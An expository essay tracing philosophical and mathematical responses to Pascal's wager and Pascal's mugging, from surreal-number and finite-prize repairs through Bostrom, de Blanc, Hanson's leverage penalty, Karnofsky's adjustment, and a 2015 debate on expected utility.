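Even a good argument from tradition or simplicity can't by itself break the tie between wagering on one god and wagering on another. It lowers the probability of the rival gods, but in Pascal's calculation an infinite prize has the same expected value at one chance in a trillion as at one chance in two. The wager's defenders therefore need a way of calculating in which those probabilities matter.

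### Preferring the better chance

Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when the expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the option with the highest probability of winning the prize. Under this rule, wagering outright is better than tossing a coin to decide, and the coin is better than the lottery ticket. If several gods all offer infinite prizes, wagering on the most probable one is best.

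Jackson (2024), in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, imagines that you can press one of two buttons before a die is rolled. The red button gets you something infinitely good unless the die lands on 6, and the green button gets you the same thing only if it lands on 6. The ordinary sums give both buttons infinite expected utility, so a dollar for pressing the green one should be enough to persuade you, but it clearly isn't. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, conclude that the mixed-strategy and many-gods objections are "formal, but not substantive". On their view, the objections expose a fault in how philosophers write down infinite values, and people can still sensibly prefer a better chance of an infinite good.

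Oppy objects that a rule added only to rescue the wager is ad hoc. The button example is a fair answer, since it has nothing to do with God. But Schlesinger's rule isn't enough on its own, because it can't rank the three coin tosses that Chen and Rubio describe, which differ only in what happens on tails. The rule also doesn't appear in Pascal's text. Hájek accepts that it is plausible, but says that adding it produces a different argument and doesn't show that the original was valid.

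Bartha (2007), in *Taking stock of infinite value*, changes the calculation itself. He doesn't give each option a utility of its own. He compares two options, A and B, by their distance from a third option, Z:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

If Z is worth 0, A is worth 50 and B is worth 100, the ratio is 1/2. With salvation in the formula, the ordinary calculation would give ∞/∞, which has no value, so Bartha treats the ratio as the basic quantity. An even chance of salvation can then be half as good as certain salvation, while a finite good is worth zero compared with either. This breaks the tie and still makes salvation infinitely better than a dollar. Bartha claims that it also removes Hájek's worries about faithfulness to Pascal. But it replaces the rule Pascal used, because each option no longer has a single expected utility that can be maximised.

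In later work Bartha applied his ratios to the many-gods objection. He imagines someone who reconsiders the wager repeatedly, each time raising the probability of the gods that looked like good bets the time before. He accepts only probabilities that settle under this process, and some of those favour Pascal's God. A critic could fairly object that a god's generosity is a poor reason to think him more probable.

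### Infinite numbers of different sizes

Chen and Rubio keep the expected-utility rule but replace the usual infinity with one from the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Conway built each number from two sets of earlier numbers, placing it above everything in the first set and below everything in the second. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in the first set and nothing in the second, the result is ω (omega), an infinite number. Arithmetic with ω works much as it does with ordinary numbers, so ω/2 is smaller than ω, and ω + 1 is larger.

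The table shows how this affects the mixed strategies if the probability that God exists is one in ten. It leaves out the finite amounts, which are too small to change the order of the first three plans.

| Plan | Chance of wagering for God | Expected utility with ∞ | Expected utility with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager outright | 1 | ∞ | ω/10 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | ∞ | ω/20 |
| Use a lottery ticket | 1/1,000,000 | ∞ | ω/10,000,000 |
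| Never wager | 0 | Finite | Finite |

Chen and Rubio also work through a table with three gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. An ordinary life with no god has a utility of 100.

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship Athena or Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
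| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god. Worshipping Zeus then has an expected utility of 0.7ω + 10, against −0.1ω + 10 for atheism. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism has an expected utility of 0.3ω + 50 and worshipping Zeus has only 0.1ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent but, contrary to what Pascal's followers claim, can't free anyone from weighing the evidence for one religion against another.

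Their system also allows some infinities to be infinitely larger than others. If Apollo offers atheists a large enough infinite prize, atheism is the best bet even when Zeus is five times as probable. The best bet is again the one with the largest promised prize, which was Laplace's complaint about the original wager. Someone can resist this conclusion only by giving Apollo an infinitely small probability. Pascal's unbeliever can reject the wager in the same way, because a 1/ω chance of winning ω is worth exactly 1. Pascal seems to have foreseen this when he required a finite number of chances of loss.

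Hájek had considered surreal numbers himself in 2003 and thought they made the argument valid but conflicted with Pascal's theology. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity changes nothing, and Hájek reads him as holding that salvation is the best thing possible. With surreal numbers, ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is as far above ω as ω is above 1, so salvation would be almost nothing compared with some other conceivable reward. Hájek therefore sees a dilemma for any version of the wager. If nothing can be better than salvation, an even chance of it seems to be as good as certainty, but if halving the chance makes the prospect worse, something could be better than salvation.

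He found the same problem with another repair, which treats heaven as a finite pleasure that lasts forever and compares outcomes by their daily average. An endless supply of coffee worth 1 unit a day and an endless supply of cognac worth 2 both add up to infinity, but their averages are 1 and 2. Any mortal life followed by nothing averages 0. If heaven averages 1, a coin toss for heaven is worth half as much as heaven itself. The problem is that a heaven averaging 2 would be better still.

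Several writers would rather give up Pascal's theology. Chen and Rubio doubt that salvation plus an apple is no better than salvation alone. Michael Rota suggests that salvation may be the best thing for human beings as they are, and Sylvia Wenmackers points out that a larger number on the utility scale needn't correspond to any possible reward. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) may also offer a way out of the dilemma. According to Chen and Rubio, it has a model in which adding to salvation makes no difference but reducing its probability does.

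Any of these repairs makes Pascal's wager a possible counterexample again. If the man with the hamburger could improve his chance of salvation by going to Mass, he can no longer say that he is maximising expected utility as well as anyone.

### A prize of two billion

A large finite prize avoids most of this machinery. Suppose the most sceptical of Pascal's readers gives God's existence a probability of one in a billion, and a religious life costs 1 unit of utility whether or not God exists. Wagering is then worth more than refusing if

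(1/1,000,000,000 × prize) − 1 > 0

so any prize above a billion units is enough. With a prize of two billion, wagering outright has an expected utility of 1. Tossing a coin has 1/2, a ticket in the million-ticket lottery has 1/1,000,000, and refusing has 0. The mixed strategies are in the right order without any new rule or unfamiliar numbers. Hájek remarks on the irony that the rule can require someone to wager for a God with a large enough finite reward, but not for a God whose reward is ∞.

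The bet is even better for readers who think God's existence more probable. At one chance in a hundred, the same prize gives an expected gain of nearly 20 million. Hájek was therefore puzzled that Jordan, without saying how large the prize was, expected a finite wager to leave the most confident atheists unmoved.

Making the prize finite gives up Pascal's "infinity of an infinitely happy life" and means that enough money could outweigh salvation. Chen and Rubio imagine Theresa, who gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and thinks that each offers his own followers an equally good afterlife. She would not switch to Ra for any amount of money, although every extra dollar is worth the same to her. If the afterlife were worth two billion dollars to her, switching would lower her chance of it by 0.2, an expected loss of 400 million dollars, and the cult of Ra could get her to switch by paying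 slightly more. No finite utility can represent her preferences, but a surreal one can. Few people are like Theresa, though, and someone who would give up their devotion for a very large sum could still take the finite wager.

### The case for wagering now

Present-day defenders usually combine the wager with evidence for a particular religion. In *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, Rota (2016) argues that anyone who rationally gives Christianity a probability of at least one half would be irrational not to commit to living a Christian life. In a book of the same year, he supports that probability with arguments from the apparent fine-tuning of the universe and from reports of the resurrection. His wager doesn't need an infinite prize. It also limits the problem of rival gods, because if Christianity has a probability of at least one half, all its rivals together can have no more than one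 half.

Rota offers his readers roughly the bet that Pascal first offered, with even odds and a prize much larger than the stake, so he doesn't ask them to act on a tiny chance. He thinks the wager greatly reduces what arguments for Christianity need to achieve, since they only have to persuade someone that it is as likely to be true as false, and practical reasoning can then justify taking the bet. The hard part is reaching even odds, and many atheists would say that the evidence comes nowhere near supporting them.

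Jackson thinks people should wager on whichever religion is most probable among those that promise infinite goods, even if its probability is low. She suspects that many atheists and agnostics in the West would already say that, if any religion is true, it is Christianity. On her view, the wager would give them reason to choose Christianity without further evidence. To Christians who dislike gambling, she replies that everyone takes risks on incomplete information, even when trying a new restaurant.

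Jackson also makes the stronger claim that atheism and agnosticism are irrational. She assumes that at least one traditional religion is more likely to be true than the claim that atheists go to heaven and theists go to hell. But a person can't usually follow every religion at once. Suppose ten religions each have a probability of 1 per cent and each saves only its own followers, while a god who rewards only atheists has a probability of 2 per cent. The chance that one of the religions is true is 10 per cent, but following any one of them gives only a 1 per cent chance of heaven, and atheism gives 2 per cent. Her argument therefore needs some single religion to be more probable than the god who rewards only atheists. Most people probably think one is, since hardly anyone has ever believed in such a god.

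A reader might accept all of this, give Christianity one chance in a billion, and think every rival even less likely. If she values its heaven at two billion times what she would give up to live a religious life, going to church has the higher expected utility. She may still not want to go, even though the calculation contains no infinity for her to object to.

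## Pascal's mugging: the wager without infinity, 1978 to 2021

An argument can rest on a very small chance of an enormous loss, just as Pascal's rests on a chance of heaven. In the 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some critics wanted to ban the research completely. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) describes what he calls their "doomsday scenario" argument. According to this argument, an experiment might produce a lethal strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* against which people have no natural defence. Nobody can show that the probability of this is zero, and it could wipe out the human species, so no research that might lead to it is worth the risk.

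Stich was arguing against a claim someone had actually made. He quotes Anthony Mazzocchi, a spokesman for an American union of oil, chemical and atomic workers, who said in 1977 that if such a disaster had "even the smallest possibility of occurring", people must assume it would occur.

Stich replies that this argument requires people to prohibit anything that could possibly cause such a catastrophe, a principle nobody would accept. The next compound a chemist makes could be an uncontainable carcinogen, and an experiment in pollination could produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest ten years later. He also points out the parallel with Pascal's wager. A jealous god might damn only Christians, so either bet carries some chance of damnation. Similarly, giving up the research might lead to disaster if the climate changed and farmers urgently needed new crops to prevent a famine.

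This reply works well against anyone who argues from bare possibility, but less well against someone who compares the two chances. Suppose the research has a one in a million chance of killing everyone and a ban has a one in two million chance. With about four billion people alive in 1978, the ban would save an expected 2,000 lives, and its opponents would have to show that the research was worth more than that. This comparison depends on the stakes being finite, because with infinite stakes both options would have the same infinite expected loss.

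Stich accepts that scientists should estimate the risk. For an epidemic to happen, someone must create a dangerous bacterium, and it must escape, survive in nature and compete successfully with other microbes. The probability of the epidemic is the product of the probabilities of these steps, and experiments can help measure at least two of them. This advice is sensible when the size of the catastrophe is fixed, but less useful against an opponent who can make it as large as he likes.

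### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that if he doesn't get the money, he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate 3^^^^3 people on a computer and kill them.

The number is written in a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. A single arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each extra arrow means repeating the operation with one fewer arrow.

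3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

The number 3^^^3, with three arrows, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Writing it in ordinary digits would take far more material than the known universe contains. Adding a fourth arrow takes one more keystroke and makes the number incomparably larger.

Most people would laugh at the stranger. Yudkowsky asks what a chooser who insists on giving the threat a probability should do. One way to assign that probability comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The chooser imagines writing each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior probability (its probability before any evidence) for each extra bit in the program. A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than another starts out about a million times less probable.

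The stranger's claim does badly on this test. "Magic powers from outside our world" is a short phrase in English, but the program would have to describe another universe, its laws and the stranger's connection to it. But the number of victims adds almost nothing to the program's length, because a short program can calculate 3^^^^3. If each extra arrow adds eight bits to the program, it makes the threat 256 times less probable and multiplies the number of victims by far more than 256.

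A hypothesis of L bits has a prior probability of about 1/2^L, so offsetting N lives takes about log₂N bits.

| Lives at stake | Bits needed to offset them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 3^^3, or 7,625,597,484,987 | 43 |
| A googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) | 332 |
| A googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros) | 3.3 googol |

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) returns to the problem six years later. Yudkowsky thinks a full description of the stranger's story could well take more than 332 bits, which would make the story improbable enough to offset a threat to a googol lives. Offsetting a threat to a googolplex lives would take roughly a googol bits, and nobody could claim the description is that long when the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Even a googolplex is tiny compared with 3^^^3.

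Yudkowsky worried that if an artificial intelligence were built to follow such a prior, a threat like this one could dominate everything it did. In 2007 he was sure he didn't want this to happen, but he had no solution.

### Bostrom's sums

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back double its value tomorrow. When Pascal refuses, the mugger raises the offer to ten times its value. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at about one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the mugger has 20,000. Like Laplace, he trusts a promise less as it becomes more extravagant.

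The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks the chance of this is about one in a quadrillion. The mugger next asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 1/10^16.

Pascal values the money in his wallet as much as one happy day, and he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be exactly fair, but the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion.

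(1/10^16 × 10^18) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Pascal can find no mistake in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Pascal gave up the defence that had worked against the offer of 20,000 livres when he assigned the same probability to every possible promise. He could have said that his estimate depended on what the mugger promised. If he thought a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days was 200 times less likely to be kept than one of 10 quadrillion, the offer would have had an expected value of half a day, and he should have kept his wallet.

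His utilities matter as much. The promised days add up to about 2.7 quadrillion years, and someone might doubt that they would be a billion billion times as good as one happy day. If even the longest life could be at most a quadrillion times as good as a happy day, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a tenth of a day.

Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's number was too small to show the real difficulty. He would put the probability that a random stranger has such powers below 1/10^18, which makes the promise worth less than the wallet. But in the dialogue the mugger asks for Pascal's probability first, so if Pascal had named a lower one, the mugger could simply have promised more.

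### De Blanc's theorem

The mugger's story is one of countless strange hypotheses, and someone who takes it seriously has no obvious reason to ignore the others. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that, under certain assumptions, a chooser who takes them all into account cannot calculate an expected utility for anything new.

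De Blanc treats the world as an unknown rule that takes in a number, standing for an action, and gives back another number, standing for the result. The chooser has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. De Blanc makes these assumptions:

- The chooser gives a positive probability to every computable rule (one that a computer program could carry out) that fits the results so far.
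- Some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities. A prior that halves with each extra bit of program meets this condition.
- Utility depends only on the result and has no limit. Ignoring plus and minus signs, it is always at least as large as some unbounded function that a program can calculate.

The expected utility of the new input is then undefined.

The proof uses a sequence of numbers that grows faster than any program can match. Suppose all possible programs are put in a list and the first n are run on the new input. B(n) is the largest number that any of them produces before stopping. No program can stay ahead of B(n) forever. If one could, then once n was large enough for the first n programs to include it, it would produce a number larger than B(n), which is impossible because B(n) is the largest number any of them produces.

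For each record, de Blanc constructs a rule that agrees with everything the chooser has seen and then produces a result whose utility is at least as large as the record in absolute value. The rule's probability has a lower limit that a program can calculate, so B(n) exceeds 1 divided by that limit infinitely often. For infinitely many rules, then, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 or at most −1, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size does not converge.

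The St Petersburg game has a similar problem, because every row of its table adds half a coin to the total. But its prizes are all gains, so the total grows to infinity. In de Blanc's sum, some rules may bring enormous losses, so the total can swing back and forth without approaching any value, even infinity. His theorem implies that a utility function that a program can calculate always gives finite expected utilities if it is bounded, and never does if it is unbounded.

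De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extended the result from single actions to whole plans. He considered his most doubtful assumption to be that utility depends only on what the chooser perceives. This is like supposing that people care about how their families appear to them rather than about their families. He suggested several ways to escape the result, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can calculate, and thought the simplest was to bound utility. According to the entry on the mugging at the discussion site LessWrong, people sometimes mistakenly take de Blanc to have shown that unbounded utility is always inconsistent.

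The theorem also complicates the charge that maximizing expected utility requires people to pay muggers. The rule requires Bostrom's Pascal to pay because he considers only one far-fetched hypothesis. If he considered them all, paying and refusing would both have undefined expected utilities, and the rule wouldn't recommend either. A critic can therefore object that the rule gives bad advice to someone who considers only one such hypothesis, or that it gives no advice to someone who considers them all.

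### How the mugging differs from the wager

Jordan's finite wager had already replaced Pascal's infinite prize with a large one. The mugging also removes the religion and lets the mugger choose how much to promise.

| | Pascal's wager | Pascal's mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | An infinity of happy life | Any finite number of lives or happy days |
| Probability | Any positive chance | Tiny, but large enough for the prize |
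| Source of the promise | A long religious tradition | A stranger who wants money |
| Rival promises | Tie, because all are infinite | Cancel only if their chances are almost equal |
| Room for exploitation | A lifelong commitment to one religion | Anyone can demand money by naming a large number |

According to an entry on the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do good effectively, the mugging is a separate problem from the known paradoxes of infinity. This is true of Bostrom's sums, which are finite, but the problem involves infinity again once the chooser considers infinitely many hypotheses, as de Blanc's chooser does.

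The finite version avoids several objections to the wager. As with Jordan's finite wager, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is worse than paying, and the prize can be measured on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale. The argument doesn't depend on whether salvation could be better than it is, or whether infinite utility makes sense. Pascal can also hand over his wallet without believing the mugger, so he doesn't need holy water or masses to help him believe.

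Rival promises are harder to deal with. Yudkowsky thought they defeated the original wager, because infinite prizes are all the same size and could cancel out. In the mugging, the mugger might instead punish anyone who pays by taking away as many happy days as he promised. This possibility could cancel Bostrom's offer without being exactly as likely as the reward. Pascal expects to gain 100 days and gives up one, so he should refuse if the two probabilities are within 1 per cent of each other. But if the mugger promises a million times more, the probabilities must be within one part in a hundred million. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, they would have to match almost perfectly.

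A reader of the 2007 post asked why paying the mugger should make the deaths less likely rather than more likely. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. That is a weak reason to believe a man who claims magic powers, but it may be enough to make the two outcomes unequally likely. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2013, arguing that even if saving and killing were equally likely before the mugger spoke, his words would hardly be exactly as likely under both hypotheses.

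Another reader refused to pay because others would hear about it, and anyone could then control him by inventing large enough numbers. An expected-utility calculation can include this harm. If paying once leads to a thousand more muggings, and each takes the equivalent of one happy day, Pascal loses 1,001 days by accepting Bostrom's deal and should refuse it. But the mugger could make up for the extra loss by promising eleven times as much. Pascal will almost certainly end up poorer, but because the loss isn't guaranteed, the mugging, like the wager, isn't a money pump.

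### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson answered Yudkowsky by looking at who would be in a position to affect so many people. If one person decides the fate of N others, then at most about one person in N can be in that position. Before hearing any evidence, you should therefore give a probability of about 1/N to being that person. Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty. It makes the expected number of lives saved

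1/N × N = 1

however many lives the mugger mentions.

Laplace had also multiplied the prize by a factor close to 1/n, but he derived the factor from the motives of lying witnesses. Hanson's penalty doesn't depend on who is speaking, so an honest scientist's claim that your choice would affect N people would be penalized as much as a mugger's.

This led to Yudkowsky's main objection in 2013. He imagines that the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and, when his listener refuses, opens a hole in the sky edged with blue fire. The listener still refuses. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, the listener would need something like a googol bits of evidence, and a century of eyesight at a million bits a second would provide only about 3 × 10^15. It would always be more likely that his brain had produced the experience by accident.

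Yudkowsky then supposes that the listener is a physicist whose colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, and whether those people ever live depends on what happens on Earth now. The rule meant to stop muggers therefore requires the physicist to reject the equations, however well they fit. This is a worse result than losing five dollars, because the rule now determines which laws of nature the physicist can accept.

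Even with the penalty, strong enough evidence can justify paying the mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. Seeing it raises the probability that he is telling the truth from 1/N to about 10^9/N, and the expected number of lives saved from one to about a billion. The listener should then pay, even though he still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. The decision now depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives the mugger promises to save.

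Yudkowsky found this reply suspiciously clever. In that situation he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong, since someone who judges probabilities well should almost never get strong evidence for something they had given a probability of one in 10^100. A reasonable person would probably react this way, but it means that the penalty is only a first guess, which he would abandon if he saw strong evidence such as the sky opening.

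A simpler problem is that the leverage penalty alone still recommends paying, since one expected life for five dollars is a bargain. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the listener even haggles the price down to a penny. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the penalty for long descriptions. If the mugger's story takes 20 bits to describe, five dollars buys about a millionth of an expected life, or about $5 million per life, and most charities can offer better value. He kept this combination because he could see no better prior, but he called the problem "wide-open".

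Hanson's reasoning also fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's. Bostrom's mugger promises a very long life to Pascal himself, so no one is deciding the fate of a crowd, and it isn't obvious why the probability should be so low. Yudkowsky suggests counting events instead of people, which might also cover a life of 10^18 days. But both versions make the probability Pascal assigns depend on the amount at stake. Decision theorists normally keep probability and value separate, so that a person can judge how likely something is before asking how much it matters.

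### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky's method lowers the estimate of how much good an action would do, without starting from the number of people involved. He explained it in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), on the blog of GiveWell, which he had co-founded to recommend charities. Some donors wanted to rank charities by rough estimates of the good each dollar would do, and he thought such estimates needed correcting for their unreliability.

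His everyday example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, adjusts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

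Karnofsky treats the value of an action in the same way. Suppose experience tells you that the value of your actions follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a spread, or standard deviation, of 1. Someone now estimates that one action has a value of X, and the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, with spread s. The best combined estimate is an average of 0 and X, in which each number is weighted by 1 divided by the square of its spread:

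(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 falls only to 9.9. With an error of 1 it falls to 5, and with an error of 10 it falls to about 0.1.

A mugger's claim has no support beyond his word, so Karnofsky sets the error as large as the estimate itself. With s = X, the adjusted value is

X/(1 + X²)

which is just under 1/X when X is large. The table compares this with the common argument that even a 0.01 per cent chance of a huge benefit is worth taking.

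| Estimated value, X | Value at a 0.01 per cent chance | Karnofsky's adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

Under Laplace's and Hanson's calculations, a mugger eventually gains nothing by promising more, while under Karnofsky's adjustment he weakens his own case. Karnofsky accepts this and thinks an unsupported threat to one person should carry more weight than the same threat to a hundred. His adjustment also responds to evidence better than the leverage penalty does, because a reliable estimate keeps most of its value however large it is.

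However, the result depends on how quickly the error grows. If it grows only with the square root of the estimate, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X), which approaches 1 but never exceeds it. If the error stays at 10 however large the estimate gets, the adjusted value is X/101, and the mugger can again make it as large as he wants. Setting the error equal to X is reasonable when a man in an alley makes a claim without evidence, but it is less obviously right for a careful estimate of an unlikely but enormous benefit, where someone has to judge the size of the error.

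The argument also depends on the bell curve, which makes values far from the average almost impossible. It puts the odds at about 10^23 to 1 against an action whose value is more than 10 standard deviations above the mean. A lifetime of ordinary choices can teach someone that most actions have modest effects, but it can't establish odds that extreme. The description-length prior would give enormous values much higher probabilities, and Yudkowsky's problem would return.

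Karnofsky acknowledges in GiveWell's post that his intuitions came before the mathematics. He trusted the intuitions more, and would probably have kept objecting to explicit expected-value calculations even if the mathematics had turned out to be wrong.

### The price of a pint

The mugger's demand is easier to dismiss because his story is absurd. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the philosopher Dylan Balfour replaced the magic with a plague. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 for its electricity bill. If Pascal buys the stranger a pint, the stranger says, the brewery will finish the vaccine in time.

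Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If it is real, he puts the chance that one pint will make the difference at one in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and with a billion people alive at a time, about ten quadrillion people could still live on it. The pint therefore saves an expected ten lives.

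Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway. He puts the chance of this at 99 per cent, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. If a life lasts 20,000 days, that is 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger mistakenly says 200), which is still a lot for £2, so Pascal buys the pint.

These odds are very long, but the number of lives comes from ordinary estimates of how long humanity could survive on Earth. The leverage penalty gives Pascal little protection against numbers of this size. Yudkowsky calculated that, even with 10^80 centuries of life in the future, the penalty against living early enough to affect them would be about one in 10^68. Overcoming it takes only 226 bits of evidence, which he thought a person could get by looking around a room. Pascal could still say that one in a quadrillion was far too high a probability for a story about a brewery, and Karnofsky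 would tell him to distrust an estimate based on so little evidence.

Balfour's mugger then explains that the problem arises even without him, because every action has some tiny chance of leading to human extinction. If Pascal drives to one shop, he will pass an important diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to negotiate a treaty that prevents a nuclear war. Pascal invents a reason to choose that shop anyway. It uses calming blue packaging while its rival uses fierce orange, so buying from it might one day help keep some politician calm. He suggests treating all such risks as equal, since nobody can calculate them.

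The mugger replies that having a story on each side doesn't make the two equally likely, and even a tiny difference would matter. If the shorter route saves Pascal ten minutes, and ten quadrillion lives are at stake, he should take the longer one if doing so reduces the risk of extinction by even one part in 10^22. No one can estimate a risk that precisely. Pascal might answer that he assigns equal probabilities when he has no idea which route is safer, but he has just heard about the envoy, which gives him some slight reason to prefer the other road.

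Laplace's suspicion of witnesses doesn't help Pascal here, because nobody is asking him for anything. The mugger mentions that Pascal could stop maximising expected utility. Pascal is outraged, and the mugger says he was joking.

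## The argument that expected utility is not what people want, 2015 to today

Balfour's Pascal was outraged at the idea of giving up expected utility. Yudkowsky had come closer to giving it up in 2007. Near the end of *Pascal's Mugging* he wrote that he might have an answer if he could formalise "whichever internal criterion was telling me I didn't want this to happen". He would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars, though he also wondered whether he was the one mistaken. He suggested several possible sources of his reluctance, including an instinct against arguments that anyone could use on him, a dislike of plans that would most likely end in a loss, and a habit of ignoring very small probabilities. He also noted that a mind that really chose by calculating expected utility would have no urge to look for a way out of the calculation.

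Yudkowsky mostly hoped for a better way of assigning probabilities. In 2015 a LessWrong user argued more radically, from the same reluctance, that people should stop choosing by averages.

### A counterexample older than the axioms

In March 2015, a critic asked why anyone should choose by the mean of the possible utilities rather than the median. Vaniver (2015), in *Vaniver comments on Open thread, Mar. 2*, answered that von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof holds even for a single bet, and invited the critic to find a counterexample. The critic replied that Pascal's wager is the counterexample, and that it is older than the axioms. In the critic's view, the wager "violates what humans want", although someone who accepts it need not be inconsistent. The critic was probably Houshalter, who made the same case that September in *Against Expected Utility* (2015).

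The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In the wager and the mugging, someone who maximises expected utility has to accept the bet.
2. Most people don't want to accept it, even after someone has explained the calculation to them.
3. Their reluctance doesn't come from a mistake about the chances or the prizes.
4. A rule of choice is right for people only if it leads to choices they want, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee that.
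5. Expected utility is therefore the wrong rule for most people.

The critic had no survey to support the empirical claim about most people. For the more philosophical claim about what makes a rule right, the critic argued that no law of the universe requires anyone to maximise expected utility, so the only question is whether people want to.

The critic also argued that someone who fully believed in expected utility would see nothing wrong with paying the mugger, and so would not need clever arguments about utilities or probabilities to avoid it. Defenders of the rule do tend to produce such arguments when they discuss the case. This suggests that they don't fully believe in the rule, but a person who thinks a stranger is lying also has an ordinary reason to reconsider the odds.

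### Utility by definition

Vaniver first replied that utility is defined as the quantity whose expectation a person maximises. On this definition, someone who refuses the mugger assigns the promised happy days less utility than the mugger assumed, so maximising expected utility never required them to take the bet.

A small example makes this clearer. Suppose a woman's choices between gambles have given three outcomes, A, B and C, the utilities 0, 1 and 2. A salesman offers her a new outcome, D, and tells her that its utility is 4. If he is right, she must have all of these preferences:

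- An even chance of A or D is exactly as good to her as C.
- A one in four chance of D, and otherwise A, is exactly as good as B.
- A one in three chance of D, and otherwise B, is exactly as good as C.

If she has any other view of these gambles, the utility of D isn't 4. Vaniver adds that the existence of the number 4 doesn't guarantee that any outcome has that utility. By the same reasoning, a mugger can't set the utility of an outcome by naming a large number of lives, because utilities come from the gambles the chooser would accept.

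The critic called this a tautology, equivalent to saying that maximising expected utility maximises expected utility. If no refusal can break the rule, the rule can't help a person decide whether to refuse. Vaniver agreed that it was a tautology but thought it a deep one. Vaniver argued that the rule extends a person's existing preferences to new situations, much as logic extends beliefs, so it can't be blamed for those preferences.

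If this reply is right, no single refusal of the wager can be a counterexample to expected utility, but the reply also weakens Pascal's argument. If a reader who skips Mass has only shown that salvation has little utility for him, then expected utility gives him no reason to go. His preferences could still be inconsistent under the rule, but showing this would take more than one preference. Vaniver said that a real counterexample would have to look like Allais's, in which a person confirms two preferences and then rejects what follows from them together.

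Part of the disagreement was about the word "utility". Houshalter used it to mean how desirable an outcome is, with the number of lives saved as an example. A commenter on *Against Expected Utility* objected that this combined two different ideas, since a count of lives needn't be the quantity that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem produces. Houshalter, who was objecting to the averaging, offered to use another word. Houshalter also made the stronger claim that no utility function, whatever it measures, would lead someone who maximised its expectation to make the choices people want.

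### Blaming the probabilities

Vaniver also thought that people reject the wager and the mugging because a claim like "you receive infinite utility from X" gives them no real evidence about their future. In Vaniver's view, how likely an action is to have a given result is a question for physics, a bad answer is not a flaw in decision theory, and expected utility works "if you feed it the right inputs".

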